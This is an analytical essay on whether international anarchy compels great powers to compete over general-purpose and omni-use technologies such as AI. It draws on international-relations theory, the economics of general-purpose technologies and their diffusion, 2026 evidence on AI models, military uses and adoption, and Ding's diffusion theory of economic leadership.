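# Great-power competition over general-purpose and omni-use technologies

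## The question and the terms it rests on

Great powers, the states able to contend militarily and economically with the strongest, compete over technology as well as territory and trade. Some of these technologies have one main purpose, as a nuclear warhead does. Others, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, spread through whole economies and also changed armed forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) looks similarly broad, and the United States and China both treat it as a source of national power. One long-standing explanation for such rivalry is that no government stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself. The question is whether the lack of a higher government forces great powers to compete over a technology with many uses, or only allows them to.

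AI makes the question harder because one model can draw up a company's accounts, find flaws in software and help plan an air strike. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share a single underlying model. Fable, which anyone could buy, got the highest score of any model on a test of senior-level financial reasoning. Mythos went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, because a model this good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software makes cyberattacks easier and cheaper. The products differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems screen requests to Fable and pass those about hacking, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic lifts some of these screens for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the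 same arrangement for the versions that followed in November.

Armed forces use these general models too. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) points out that Claude, which people use to draft marketing emails, also served US Central Command in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, staff there used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is also used for both office work and targeting. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data center lawsuit* (Terrill, 2026) reports a court statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who listed Grok's missions as "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Grok does this work inside the Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's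 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, that software combines radar signals, drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, finds the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to strike it.

Stanley made his statement in support of a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit against the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres, so he had reason to stress how much the Pentagon needs Grok. He credited the model with greater efficiency in a campaign that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in four days, but he did not explain how operators used it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* covers the same filing but attributes those strikes to Maven as a whole, which first ran on Claude. Grok's own share is unclear, but Stanley affirmed under oath that it was part of the system, which is enough to support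 the point about mixed uses.

A state that wants the model for bookkeeping cannot easily forgo the targeting, because it would have to give up the model or rely on rules of use that its own government can change. A rival sees chips, data centres and engineers, which look much the same whichever use the state intends, so a prudent rival prepares for the worst. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure.

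### The basic terms

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist most closely associated with the idea, described it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) as "the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force". Relations under anarchy in this sense can be orderly, although the word means disorder in everyday speech. But if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit some use of AI and one of them cheated, no police force could make it comply.

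The United States and China are the great powers that matter most in AI. Britain's government has announced a plan to "unleash AI" across its departments, but wanting the technology is not enough to make a state a contender. According to RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025), computing power, AI companies and large university departments are mostly in the existing superpowers, and AI is unlikely to make a middle power one of them.

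Economists call a technology general-purpose when it is in wide use, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity is the standard example. It lit streets, carried messages and drove machine tools, and people kept finding new uses for it for decades. A general-purpose technology must have a variety of uses as well as many users. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) borrows the economists' example of the screw, which is used in nearly every industry but only to fasten things together.

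A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, but it may have very few of either. Jet engines, for example, are used mostly to power airliners and fighters. Ding and Dafoe note that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. As a rough test, they point out that people speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army but have no such word for aircraft engines. They admit that the border is fuzzy, and some scholars count aircraft as general-purpose.

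A technology is omni-use when it has so many civilian and military uses that sorting them into two classes no longer helps. In Nexthink's summary, Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* lists omni-use among four features of AI that could lead to catastrophe. The obvious example is a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time. Anthropic's trouble with Fable illustrates why two classes are too few. The same question about a software flaw can come from an engineer who means to repair it or from an intruder, so the company has to screen by topic, and it concedes that its screens also catch harmless requests.

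A technology can qualify as general-purpose and as omni-use at different times. "General-purpose" refers to its effects on an economy, which take years to appear, while "omni-use" refers to whether anyone can separate its uses, a question that arises for a frontier model on the day of release. The economic effects follow diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users through an economy or an armed force. According to Ding and Dafoe, electricity took many decades to spread across the branches of the military, even though its military value was visible early.

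Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. It requires land and electricity. The lawsuit over xAI's turbines, for example, concerns 27 turbines that power two data centres. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access over the internet can watch what customers do, refuse requests and close accounts. A company that publishes its weights, a practice known as open weights, lets anyone download the model and run it on their own machines, and cannot recall it afterwards.

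### Who leads in AI in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models, though which company leads depends on the test. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 206 tasks in fields that include finance, biology, chip design and cybersecurity, and Astra came first.

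The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since the first publicly available proprietary model reached the same score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 against Fable 5.2's 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a new model comes out; Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

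Three months is probably the low end of the range. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October, basing 60 per cent of it on private tests or withheld answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one grew from 3 points to 12. Some open-weight models may have done well before partly because their developers could see the older questions, but the firm also added new tasks, so the wider gap does not prove this. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months, under pressure from American export controls on chips. None of these figures includes models that the laboratories have built but not released.

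The American and Chinese AI industries also work differently, which a ranking of single models does not show. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese field as dozens of companies that care more about practical applications and diffusion. One of them, the food-delivery firm Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The United States is some months ahead in having the best model, but that lead may not matter much if national advantage comes from putting good models to use everywhere.

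### Competition, restraint and hedging

A great power can compete for a technology like this, hold back or hedge. Governments describe their motives in whatever way suits them, so it helps to define each response in advance by what an outside observer would see.

A state competing over a technology spends to get ahead of its rivals, puts the technology to use quickly and tries to deny it to others. Examples from the United States include export controls, the "AI-first" military strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026, and the Justice Department's intervention in an air-pollution case, where it argued that xAI's power supply is a matter of national security.

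A state shows restraint when it has both the means and a motive to do something but does not do it, whether by agreement or alone. A country without advanced chips is therefore not showing restraint when it fails to train a frontier model. Nor is a state that stops using a product only to change suppliers. Hours before the strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but the order followed a dispute with Anthropic, and Olson reports that the plan was to replace Claude with a more compliant rival.

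A state that hedges spends money to protect itself against several possible futures, including ones it does not expect, so outsiders would see some spending that will be wasted if its main forecast is right. RAND says hedging might be warranted in case AI transforms societies fast enough to cause upheaval, or in case it disappoints and an investment bubble bursts. In April 2025 RAND saw no major power hedging against AI and thought all of them appeared to be betting on it. Loose use of the word "hedging" can hide this difference. The summary of Williams (2026), *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, says the United States is "hedging" its bets on leadership through frontier models, but it describes a large stake on one route that a cheaper, open alternative may undercut.

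Some acts fit more than one heading. When a Chinese firm trains a model on Chinese chips, it insures the country against losing access to foreign chips and also builds up an industry that competes with them. Asking what the state gave up helps classify such acts. A state that hedges gives up something even if all goes well, while a state that shows restraint gives up an advantage it could have gained.

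### Permitting competition and compelling it

Saying that anarchy permits states to compete is different from saying that it compels them to, but the two claims are easily confused. Waltz made both kinds of claim. In *Man, the State and War* (1959), he wrote that wars occur because "there is nothing to prevent them", and an essay from E-International Relations discusses whether that makes anarchy an actual cause of war or only a condition that allows it. Taken literally, Waltz's sentence supports only the second reading, because the lack of anything to prevent war doesn't explain why a state would start one.

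By 1988 Waltz was making a stronger claim, that competition and conflict "stem directly" from life under anarchy. States must provide for their own security, and they see threats everywhere. When one arms in self-defence, its neighbours feel threatened and respond, which confirms its original fears. This can happen even if no state is greedy or aggressive. But the compulsion is conditional, since states have to compete "if they are to survive and flourish". Waltz also calls the structure of the system a "constraining and disposing force", which is weaker than a force that leaves states no choice, and he says that his theory does not explain why any particular war breaks out.

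Alexander Wendt, his best-known critic, denied that the stronger claim follows. He argued that self-help, the practice of each state relying on its own strength, does "not follow either logically or causally from anarchy" but grows out of how states have treated one another (quoted in E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*). Fiammenghi, in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, replies that Wendt's slogan is true only in a trivial sense.

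Different evidence would count against each claim. If anarchy merely permits competition, an arms race and a lasting ban are both possible, and the explanation for either must lie elsewhere, in what leaders want or what the technology can do. If anarchy compels competition, a great power that could compete for a valuable technology but declines to should suffer for it or soon change course. A durable case of restraint is therefore evidence against compulsion but not against the weaker claim. A race is weaker evidence for compulsion than people tend to assume, because states may also race for profit, for prestige, or because a president likes the idea. Official talk of necessity is weak evidence as well. Stanley was trying to keep a power plant running when he told the court that the Pentagon's ability to "keep pace with adversaries" would suffer without a growing xAI.

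Compulsion also requires that the technology deliver power, since otherwise a state that abstains loses little. The war in Iran complicates the claims of both enthusiasts and alarmists. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July the American commander reportedly had few targets left, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

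## What makes a technology general-purpose, and whether AI qualifies

Most inventions add little to a state's wealth or military strength. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts a better bread oven, which helps only bakers, with steam power, which made the First Industrial Revolution economically significant. Since the early 1990s, economists have tried to identify what steam power, electricity and the computer have in common. Their work explains how such technologies make an economy richer and why this can take decades.

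### How a core technology and its users improve each other

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). Their model has one supplier, which makes a core technology such as the microchip, and several sectors that build products around it. A sector gains more from the technology than lower costs for its existing work. A passage quoted in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) gives the example of the electric motor, which saved manufacturers some energy but also let them design better factories.

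Advances in a general-purpose technology and in the products that use it reinforce each other. When a supplier improves a chip, carmakers and hospital-equipment firms find it worthwhile to develop products that the old chip could not run. Those products increase chip sales, so the supplier earns more from the next improvement than from the last. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use the term "innovational complementarities" to mean that an advance in the core technology makes research more productive in the sectors that use it.

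A simplified version of the model shows why the loop tends to run too slowly. Let z be the quality of the core technology and Tₐ the effort that sector a puts into its own inventions. Vₐ(z, Tₐ) is the gain from using the technology in that sector, before anyone subtracts costs. The complementarity means that a higher z raises the return on further Tₐ, and a higher Tₐ raises the return on further z. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg let the supplier set a price for the technology. It is simpler to suppose that the supplier captures a fixed share s of all the gains. With Σ for the sum over all sectors, C for the supplier's costs and Kₐ for the costs of sector a, the payoffs are:

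- The supplier chooses z to maximise s·ΣVₐ(z, Tₐ) − C(z).
- Sector a chooses Tₐ to maximise (1 − s)·Vₐ(z, Tₐ) − Kₐ(Tₐ).
- The best result for everyone together maximises ΣVₐ(z, Tₐ) − C(z) − ΣKₐ(Tₐ).

The supplier pays the whole cost of an improvement but receives only the share s of the value it adds, so it stops improving the technology too early. Each sector likewise pays for its own inventions but keeps only 1 − s of the gain, so it invents too little. Raising s would encourage the supplier but discourage the sectors, so no value of s corrects both problems. Besides this spillover between supplier and users, there is another among the users. When carmakers find more uses for chips, the supplier has more reason to make better chips, which also benefit hospitals, but carmakers count only their own profit when they decide how much to invent.

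Investment therefore ends up too low and can stay low. The supplier invests little because few sectors are inventing, and the sectors invest little because the core technology is not improving.

Suppose an upgrade costs the supplier 6. Each of three sectors must spend 2 to adapt to it and would then gain 5. The total gain is 15 and the total cost is 12, so the upgrade is worth making. If the supplier captures a third of the gains, it earns 5, which is less than its cost, so it does not invest, even though each sector would gain a net 1.33. If the supplier captures half, it makes a profit of 1.5 and each sector comes out 0.5 ahead. If it captures two thirds, the sectors refuse to adapt, since each would keep only 1.67 of its gain after spending 2 to get it. The upgrade happens only if the supplier's share is between 40 and 60 per cent.

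It also happens only if all three sectors adopt. With a half share, the supplier gets 5 from two adopters, again less than the 6 it has to spend. A sector that stays out because it doubts its own engineers loses only 0.5, but the supplier loses 1.5 and the other two sectors lose 0.5 each. The supplier also has to spend its 6 before it knows who will adopt. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg noted that a large and predictable customer can break this deadlock, as the Pentagon and NASA did for early microchips. Great powers have therefore been involved in these technologies partly for economic reasons.

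### Which technologies belong on the list

The model doesn't specify how widely a technology must spread, or how much invention it must prompt, to count as general-purpose. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar have done the most to define which technologies qualify. In 1998 they proposed four criteria: wide scope for improvement, many uses, a role in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. They later expanded the list to six characteristics in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* and checked electricity against each.

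| Characteristic | Electricity as the example |
|---|---|
| It develops along with a cluster of supporting technologies | Generators, transformers and transmission lines improved together |
| It enables inventions outside that cluster | Refrigerators, machine tools with their own motors, computers |
| Some of those inventions change society or politics | Electrified assembly lines produced the family car, which helped create the suburb |
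| It has no close substitute | Nothing else can power a computer |
| It has a wide array of applications | A power cut across a city stops almost everything |
| It starts crude and grows more complex | The telegraph used electricity decades before factories ran on it |

Bekar and his co-authors offer a narrower definition, which requires a technology to have many uses, and a wider one, which requires only that it be widely used. They prefer the wider one, which admits the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Ding and Dafoe are closer to the narrower definition, since they exclude the screw because it does only one job. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the 2005 book by Bekar and his co-authors, Mokyr (2006) asks why ships should count as general-purpose when screws do not, since a screw is part of nearly every machine. David and Wright had already worried, given the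 length of lists of general-purpose technologies, that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

The economic historian Alexander Field objects that the label is applied too loosely to identify the important inventions. He points out that the cotton gin greatly affected productivity despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. Field also doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to share a category. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen fails their fourth test, because a pencil can replace it, and that nobody claimed only general-purpose technologies could be important. They compare their category to "oligopoly", a term economists find useful even though no exact number of firms defines it.

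This answer rules out the pen, but it relies heavily on the absence of substitutes, which is hard to measure. Petralia (2018) reports that there is no consensus on how to identify a general-purpose technology from data. For instance, indicators that Hall and Trajtenberg built from patents could not fully describe information technology in the way the theory predicts.

Field's example of the cotton gin also matters for the rivalry between states, because a government can gain or lose a great deal through an invention with only one use. A general-purpose technology, meanwhile, need not cause upheaval. Lasers meet all six of the criteria, according to Bekar and colleagues, and are used in shops, hospitals and observatories, but they fitted into the existing economy without great disruption. Calling AI general-purpose therefore describes how it spreads and what it prompts other people to invent.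 It does not establish how large the gains will be or when they will come.

### Why the gains come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David thought electricity could explain why. His *Computer and Dynamo* treated the computer and the electric dynamo as two "general purpose engines" with parallel histories. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, cites figures from David's shorter 1990 article. In 1900, some twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Devine (1983) puts steam's share then at around 80 per cent. By 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors supplied about 78 per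 cent.

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, whatever their place in the production process. Early adopters of electricity mostly kept this arrangement. Some replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Others used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order in which work passed through them, on a single floor, in a lighter building that no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

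Few owners did this before the 1920s, because their old factories still worked and replacing them did not pay. Utility power became much cheaper only after about 1914. Working out the details for each kind of factory also took, in David's account, a body of experienced architects and electrical engineers that did not yet exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified raised their output and productivity compared with those who did not. It attributes the delays partly to the need for better electricity transmission and financial markets, which no single factory owner could provide.

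Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. In American manufacturing, according to David and Wright, it was less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. The improvement reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories, where one careless worker could hold up the whole line. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* also supports caution about electricity's role. It examines manufacturing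 in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds that the spread of electric power brought no general boost to productivity and that gains varied widely between countries.

Part of the delay may be an error of measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the standard accounting equation:

growth in output = (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour) + growth in productivity

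Statisticians calculate productivity as the part of output that measured inputs don't explain. But a firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to retrain its staff, redesign its processes and write software, and little of this appears in the accounts as investment. If a firm with 50 workers making 100 units a year takes five of them off production for a year to redesign the work, output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because the statistics count all 50 workers but leave out the valuable new way of working that the firm has created. When the five return, output rises to 103. Measured productivity then rises sharply, but part of the rise is a return on the unrecorded investment. The fall and later rise trace a J shape. The error disappears once the firm's unrecorded investment settles at a steady rate.

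Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use stock market values to estimate the size of the hidden investment. If each dollar of a firm's computers is associated with several dollars of its market value, they attribute much of the excess to training, software and reorganisation that the balance sheet leaves out. In the later version of the paper, they estimate that the level of American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the effect. They judged the effect of AI to be small at the time, but growing.

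Their estimate depends on share prices being roughly right. If investors are too optimistic about AI, as in RAND's scenario of a bubble that bursts, the method will overstate the amount of capital. A more basic problem is that productivity is also low at first with a technology that will never raise it, so an early dip cannot confirm that a rise will follow. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge rival explanations for the slow growth of the 2010s, including economist Robert Gordon's view that the technology's promise was unfounded.

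Bekar and colleagues deny that a general-purpose technology has to cause a slowdown or a surge in productivity growth. They say only the early formal models predicted both, because their designers built them to do so. If that is right, AI could qualify as a general-purpose technology even if productivity growth is weak.

### Early tests of AI

In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed AI as a candidate general-purpose technology because it was "potentially pervasive", improved over time and could prompt inventions elsewhere. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) compared emerging technologies by how often, and where, employers asked for the relevant skills in online job advertisements. Most earlier tests relied on hindsight, so their results came too late for managers choosing a strategy. Job advertisements show that firms want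 to use a technology before they have a product to sell. Goldfarb and his co-authors checked their approach against established methods based on patents, and found that machine learning and related data-science skills formed a cluster "relatively likely" to be general-purpose. This result ranks machine learning above the other candidates but doesn't establish that it was already a general-purpose technology.

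In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues examined which jobs language models could affect. Human annotators, and separately GPT-4, rated some 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it took, with no loss of quality. About 80 per cent of American workers were in jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent were in jobs with at least half exposed. A chatbot alone would speed up about 15 per cent of all tasks, rising to between 47 and 56 per cent with software built on top of the models.

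The difference between 15 per cent and about half comes from software that other firms had yet to write, which is the kind of invention Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind. But exposure measures only what might happen. Three of the four authors were affiliated with OpenAI, and the raters had to guess how well a model would do each task.

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) made the sharpest objection before chatbots were popular, calling the general-purpose label for AI premature and possibly wrong in the long run. In their view, the concept describes an individual technology, while AI is a growing system, more like infrastructure. Bekar and colleagues can answer that electricity is also an evolving body of knowledge spread over many devices, and that the dynamo alone was never the general-purpose technology. The objection is still useful for thinking about rivalry between states, since different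 countries can hold different parts of a system.

### The evidence in 2026

AI meets the criterion of continued improvement. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. AI has also become one of the technologies that support its own development, much as computers help engineers design the next generation of chips. In its October 2026 securities filing, as Infobae reported, Anthropic attributed over 90 per cent of its September code contributions to Claude.

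AI also has a wide range of uses, from bookkeeping to choosing targets in Iran, but its adoption is more limited. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Use at work is rising only gradually across the economy. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent use it every day.

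These surveys count users but show little about how deeply AI has changed their work. A firm that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations around the technology. The first firm is like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the shafts in place.

The financial results suggest that many firms are at that early stage. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), output per hour in the third quarter was higher than a year earlier, but the increase was at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in that quarter, and Axios credits part of an upward revision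 to investment driven by the AI build-out. But building data centres adds to output whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for them. So far the national figures show no surge like that of the 1920s. The J-curve would explain that, but so would AI having a smaller effect than its makers expect.

Since the early tests, the evidence has changed most on the criterion of invention in other fields. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the day after publication. OpenAI's GPT-6 models have designed new proteins, about 11 per cent of which attached to their targets in laboratory tests. In September the drug developer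 Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a late-stage trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

The theory concerns invention by the industries that use a technology, but the work on HAWK and the proteins came from AI suppliers. Insilico's drug and the mathematicians' papers are therefore better evidence, although a mathematics paper is far from being a product and the lead investigator of Insilico's trial expects approval to take three to four years. AI now meets this criterion in research and software, but there is still little evidence that it does in most of the economy, including builders, hospitals and shops.

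It is not yet clear whether AI lacks close substitutes. Bekar and colleagues suggest imagining that electricity vanished and counting the technologies that would vanish with it. If AI vanished tomorrow, driverless taxis would stop, but people in most offices would go back to doing the work themselves, more slowly. More things will depend on AI as firms build products around it. It is also too early to say whether AI will transform society and politics as the car and the internet did. The same economists judge that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with its status in between open to argument. AI in 2026 is much further along than the computer was in 1950, since it already has a wide range of uses and is improving quickly, but few industries depend on it yet.

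AI may spread faster than electricity did. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that adoption depends on both a technology's benefits and what users must spend to adapt to it. Factory owners in 1900 had buildings and drive shafts that were too good to scrap, while most firms today can reach an AI model through computers they already own. Firms still have to reorganise their work, which was also slow when factories electrified in the 1920s. AI agents that can take over whole projects might do some of that reorganising.

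## How general-purpose technologies change which economies lead

A general-purpose technology changes the ranking of economies only when one country gains from it sooner or gains more than others. Some scholars expect that country to be the one that makes the breakthroughs and dominates the new industries that follow. Others expect it to be the one that uses the technology most widely, whoever invented it. American companies lead in AI models by some months, and that lead matters much more if the first view is right.

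### Two accounts of economic leadership

Leading-sector theory is the older view. A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did in Britain in the late eighteenth century. George Modelski and William Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), linked the rise of each dominant power over roughly a thousand years to bursts of innovation in such industries. In the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a great power became dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

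While a country's firms have few competitors, they can charge high prices abroad, and the profits pay for more research and for armed forces. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explains that this advantage does not last because rivals learn the leader's techniques and catch up. A government that accepts this theory will pay for breakthroughs and try to keep them from rivals.

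Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, set out the rival theory in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that he studied the three industrial revolutions for lessons about competition over AI, and that all the evidence pointed away from the standard account. His diffusion theory holds that economic leadership goes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals. "Skill infrastructure" helps a state do this. It is Ding's term for education and training that widen the pool of engineers who can apply the technology. A few brilliant people may be enough to invent a machine, but adapting it to thousands of different mills, mines and offices takes many ordinary engineers.

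A technology that raises productivity slowly across much of an economy could add more to national growth than rapid gains in a single sector. Suppose a leading sector makes up 5 per cent of an economy and its productivity grows by 10 per cent a year. That adds 0.5 percentage points to national growth. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity by only 1 per cent a year, but across 60 per cent of the economy, adds 0.6 points. This contribution can also continue for decades, and a foreign rival cannot take the gain away by copying one product.

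| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology matters most | Soon after the invention | Decades later |
| Where the advantage lies | In inventing first and keeping a monopoly | In adopting more widely than rivals |
| Breadth of growth | A few fast-growing industries | Most of the economy |
| Institutions required | Top research laboratories and star scientists | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers |

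When one country both invents a technology and spreads it widely, the two theories predict the same winner. Distinguishing them requires cases in which one country led in the new industries and another led in using the technology.

### Britain, Germany and Japan

Britain led in both ways during the first industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840, so it is not quite such a case. Ding argues that if cotton and iron had carried Britain past France and the Netherlands, growth should have surged soon after inventions such as the spinning jenny and the water frame. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary of Ding's evidence, productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades later, as factories and mechanisation spread to many industries. Mechanics' institutes held night lectures for working men, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists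 and entrepreneurs.

The late surge counts against the idea that a few inventions were enough. It is weaker evidence that training made the difference, because much else in Britain changed over the same decades. Ding told ECIPE that his book doesn't fully explain why Britain became a great power.

Germany is a better test of leading-sector theory. It led the chemical industry between 1870 and 1914, so the theory implies that it should have overtaken Britain, but the United States took the lead instead. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of four reviews with a response from Ding, Drezner describes the American advantage as a combination of machine tools and standardised manufacturing. Machine tools cut or shape metal, so makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles could all use them. American firms also applied basic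 chemical processes in many industries. The historian Victor Seow notes that Germany had strong scientific and educational institutions, so a general lack of education does not explain why it failed to take the lead. Ding argues that the kind of training mattered, and that American training produced more people who could apply the new methods.

The period had several general-purpose technologies, and it matters which of them drove America's rise. The Foundation for American Innovation lists electrification among the causes, but the large gains from electrifying factories came only in the 1920s, too late to explain how the United States passed Britain before 1914. Machine tools fit the dates much better. Still, a theory is easier to fit to the evidence when one can choose among several technologies after the event than when one must name the technology beforehand.

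In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and excelled in semiconductors and computer hardware. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, as leading-sector theory implied, but it did not. Ding's explanation is that computers spread further through the American economy, including services, because American universities had trained a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, think this case most clearly distinguishes the theories. A country with an early monopoly on a technology might also be the one most likely to spread it at home, which would make it hard to tell whether the monopoly or the diffusion led to economic leadership. Japan had strong new industries without wide diffusion, and it did not become the leading economy.

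Three cases are very few, so Ding added a statistical test of whether countries with more training in software engineering also made more use of computers, using a broader set of countries than the great powers. Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence as support for its thesis. The test covers only the link between skills and adoption, though. The evidence that wide adoption leads to economic leadership over rivals still comes from the three historical cases, because very few countries have ever been in a position to take the lead.

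### Objections to the diffusion theory

David Kang, a scholar of East Asia, argues more simply that Japan failed because it was too small. By his figures, it had about a third of America's population, so it would have needed three times America's income per head to match America's total output. Kang also blames politics. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, which he attributes more to the country's unwillingness to reform than to how it used computers.

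Ding replies that Japan had about half of America's population, and that he measures power by combining the size of an economy with its efficiency. Japan's income per head peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total output reached 71 per cent, so the challenge was real. But those two figures must use different measures, because a country with half the people and 85 per cent of the income per head would have an economy about 42 per cent as large. The 71 per cent figure comes from converting yen into dollars in the mid-1990s, when the yen was unusually strong. Kang's point about size therefore still holds in part. So does his point about reform, which Ding does not address. The two explanations may overlap, since a country that puts off reform will probably also be slow to reorganise its offices around computers.

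Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and a country may need different institutions if green energy spreads more widely than AI. Wei and Solingen similarly argue that the explanation is circular if the only sign of good skill infrastructure is that diffusion followed. They want Ding to say beforehand which training arrangements work.

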